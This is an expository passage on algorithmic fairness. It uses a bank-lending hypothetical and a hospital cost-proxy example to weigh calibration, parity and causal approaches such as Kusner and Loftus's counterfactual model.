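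Now suppose the clerks treat everyone alike, and the 20 women really do miss the ten-day deadline because of unpredictable childcare bills. Checking the payment dates would change nothing. Women's true repayment rate would be 70%, and a score of 0.4 would be accurate for those with poor files. The scores would satisfy equal calibration and match people's true chances of repaying, but the women would still be at an unjust disadvantage.

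The bank could use parity or an adjusted metric to lend to more of these women, and accept more late payments. It could also let borrowers choose their payment dates, which might help them repay on time. A better target would not increase lending to these women or help borrowers repay on time.

Whether a gap counts as a distortion also depends on what an institution wants to know. The hospital's cost records were accurate, because insurers did spend less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones. That difference was real for an accountant planning next year's budget, even though its causes were unjust, but it made cost a misleading measure for a nurse looking for the sickest patients.

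A hospital can choose to predict illness instead of cost, but a bank has less freedom to change what it predicts because it needs its loans repaid. Kusner and Loftus suggest using a causal model to estimate how often people would repay if nobody had discriminated against them. The bank might learn from that estimate whom discrimination had held back, but not who would repay a loan today.
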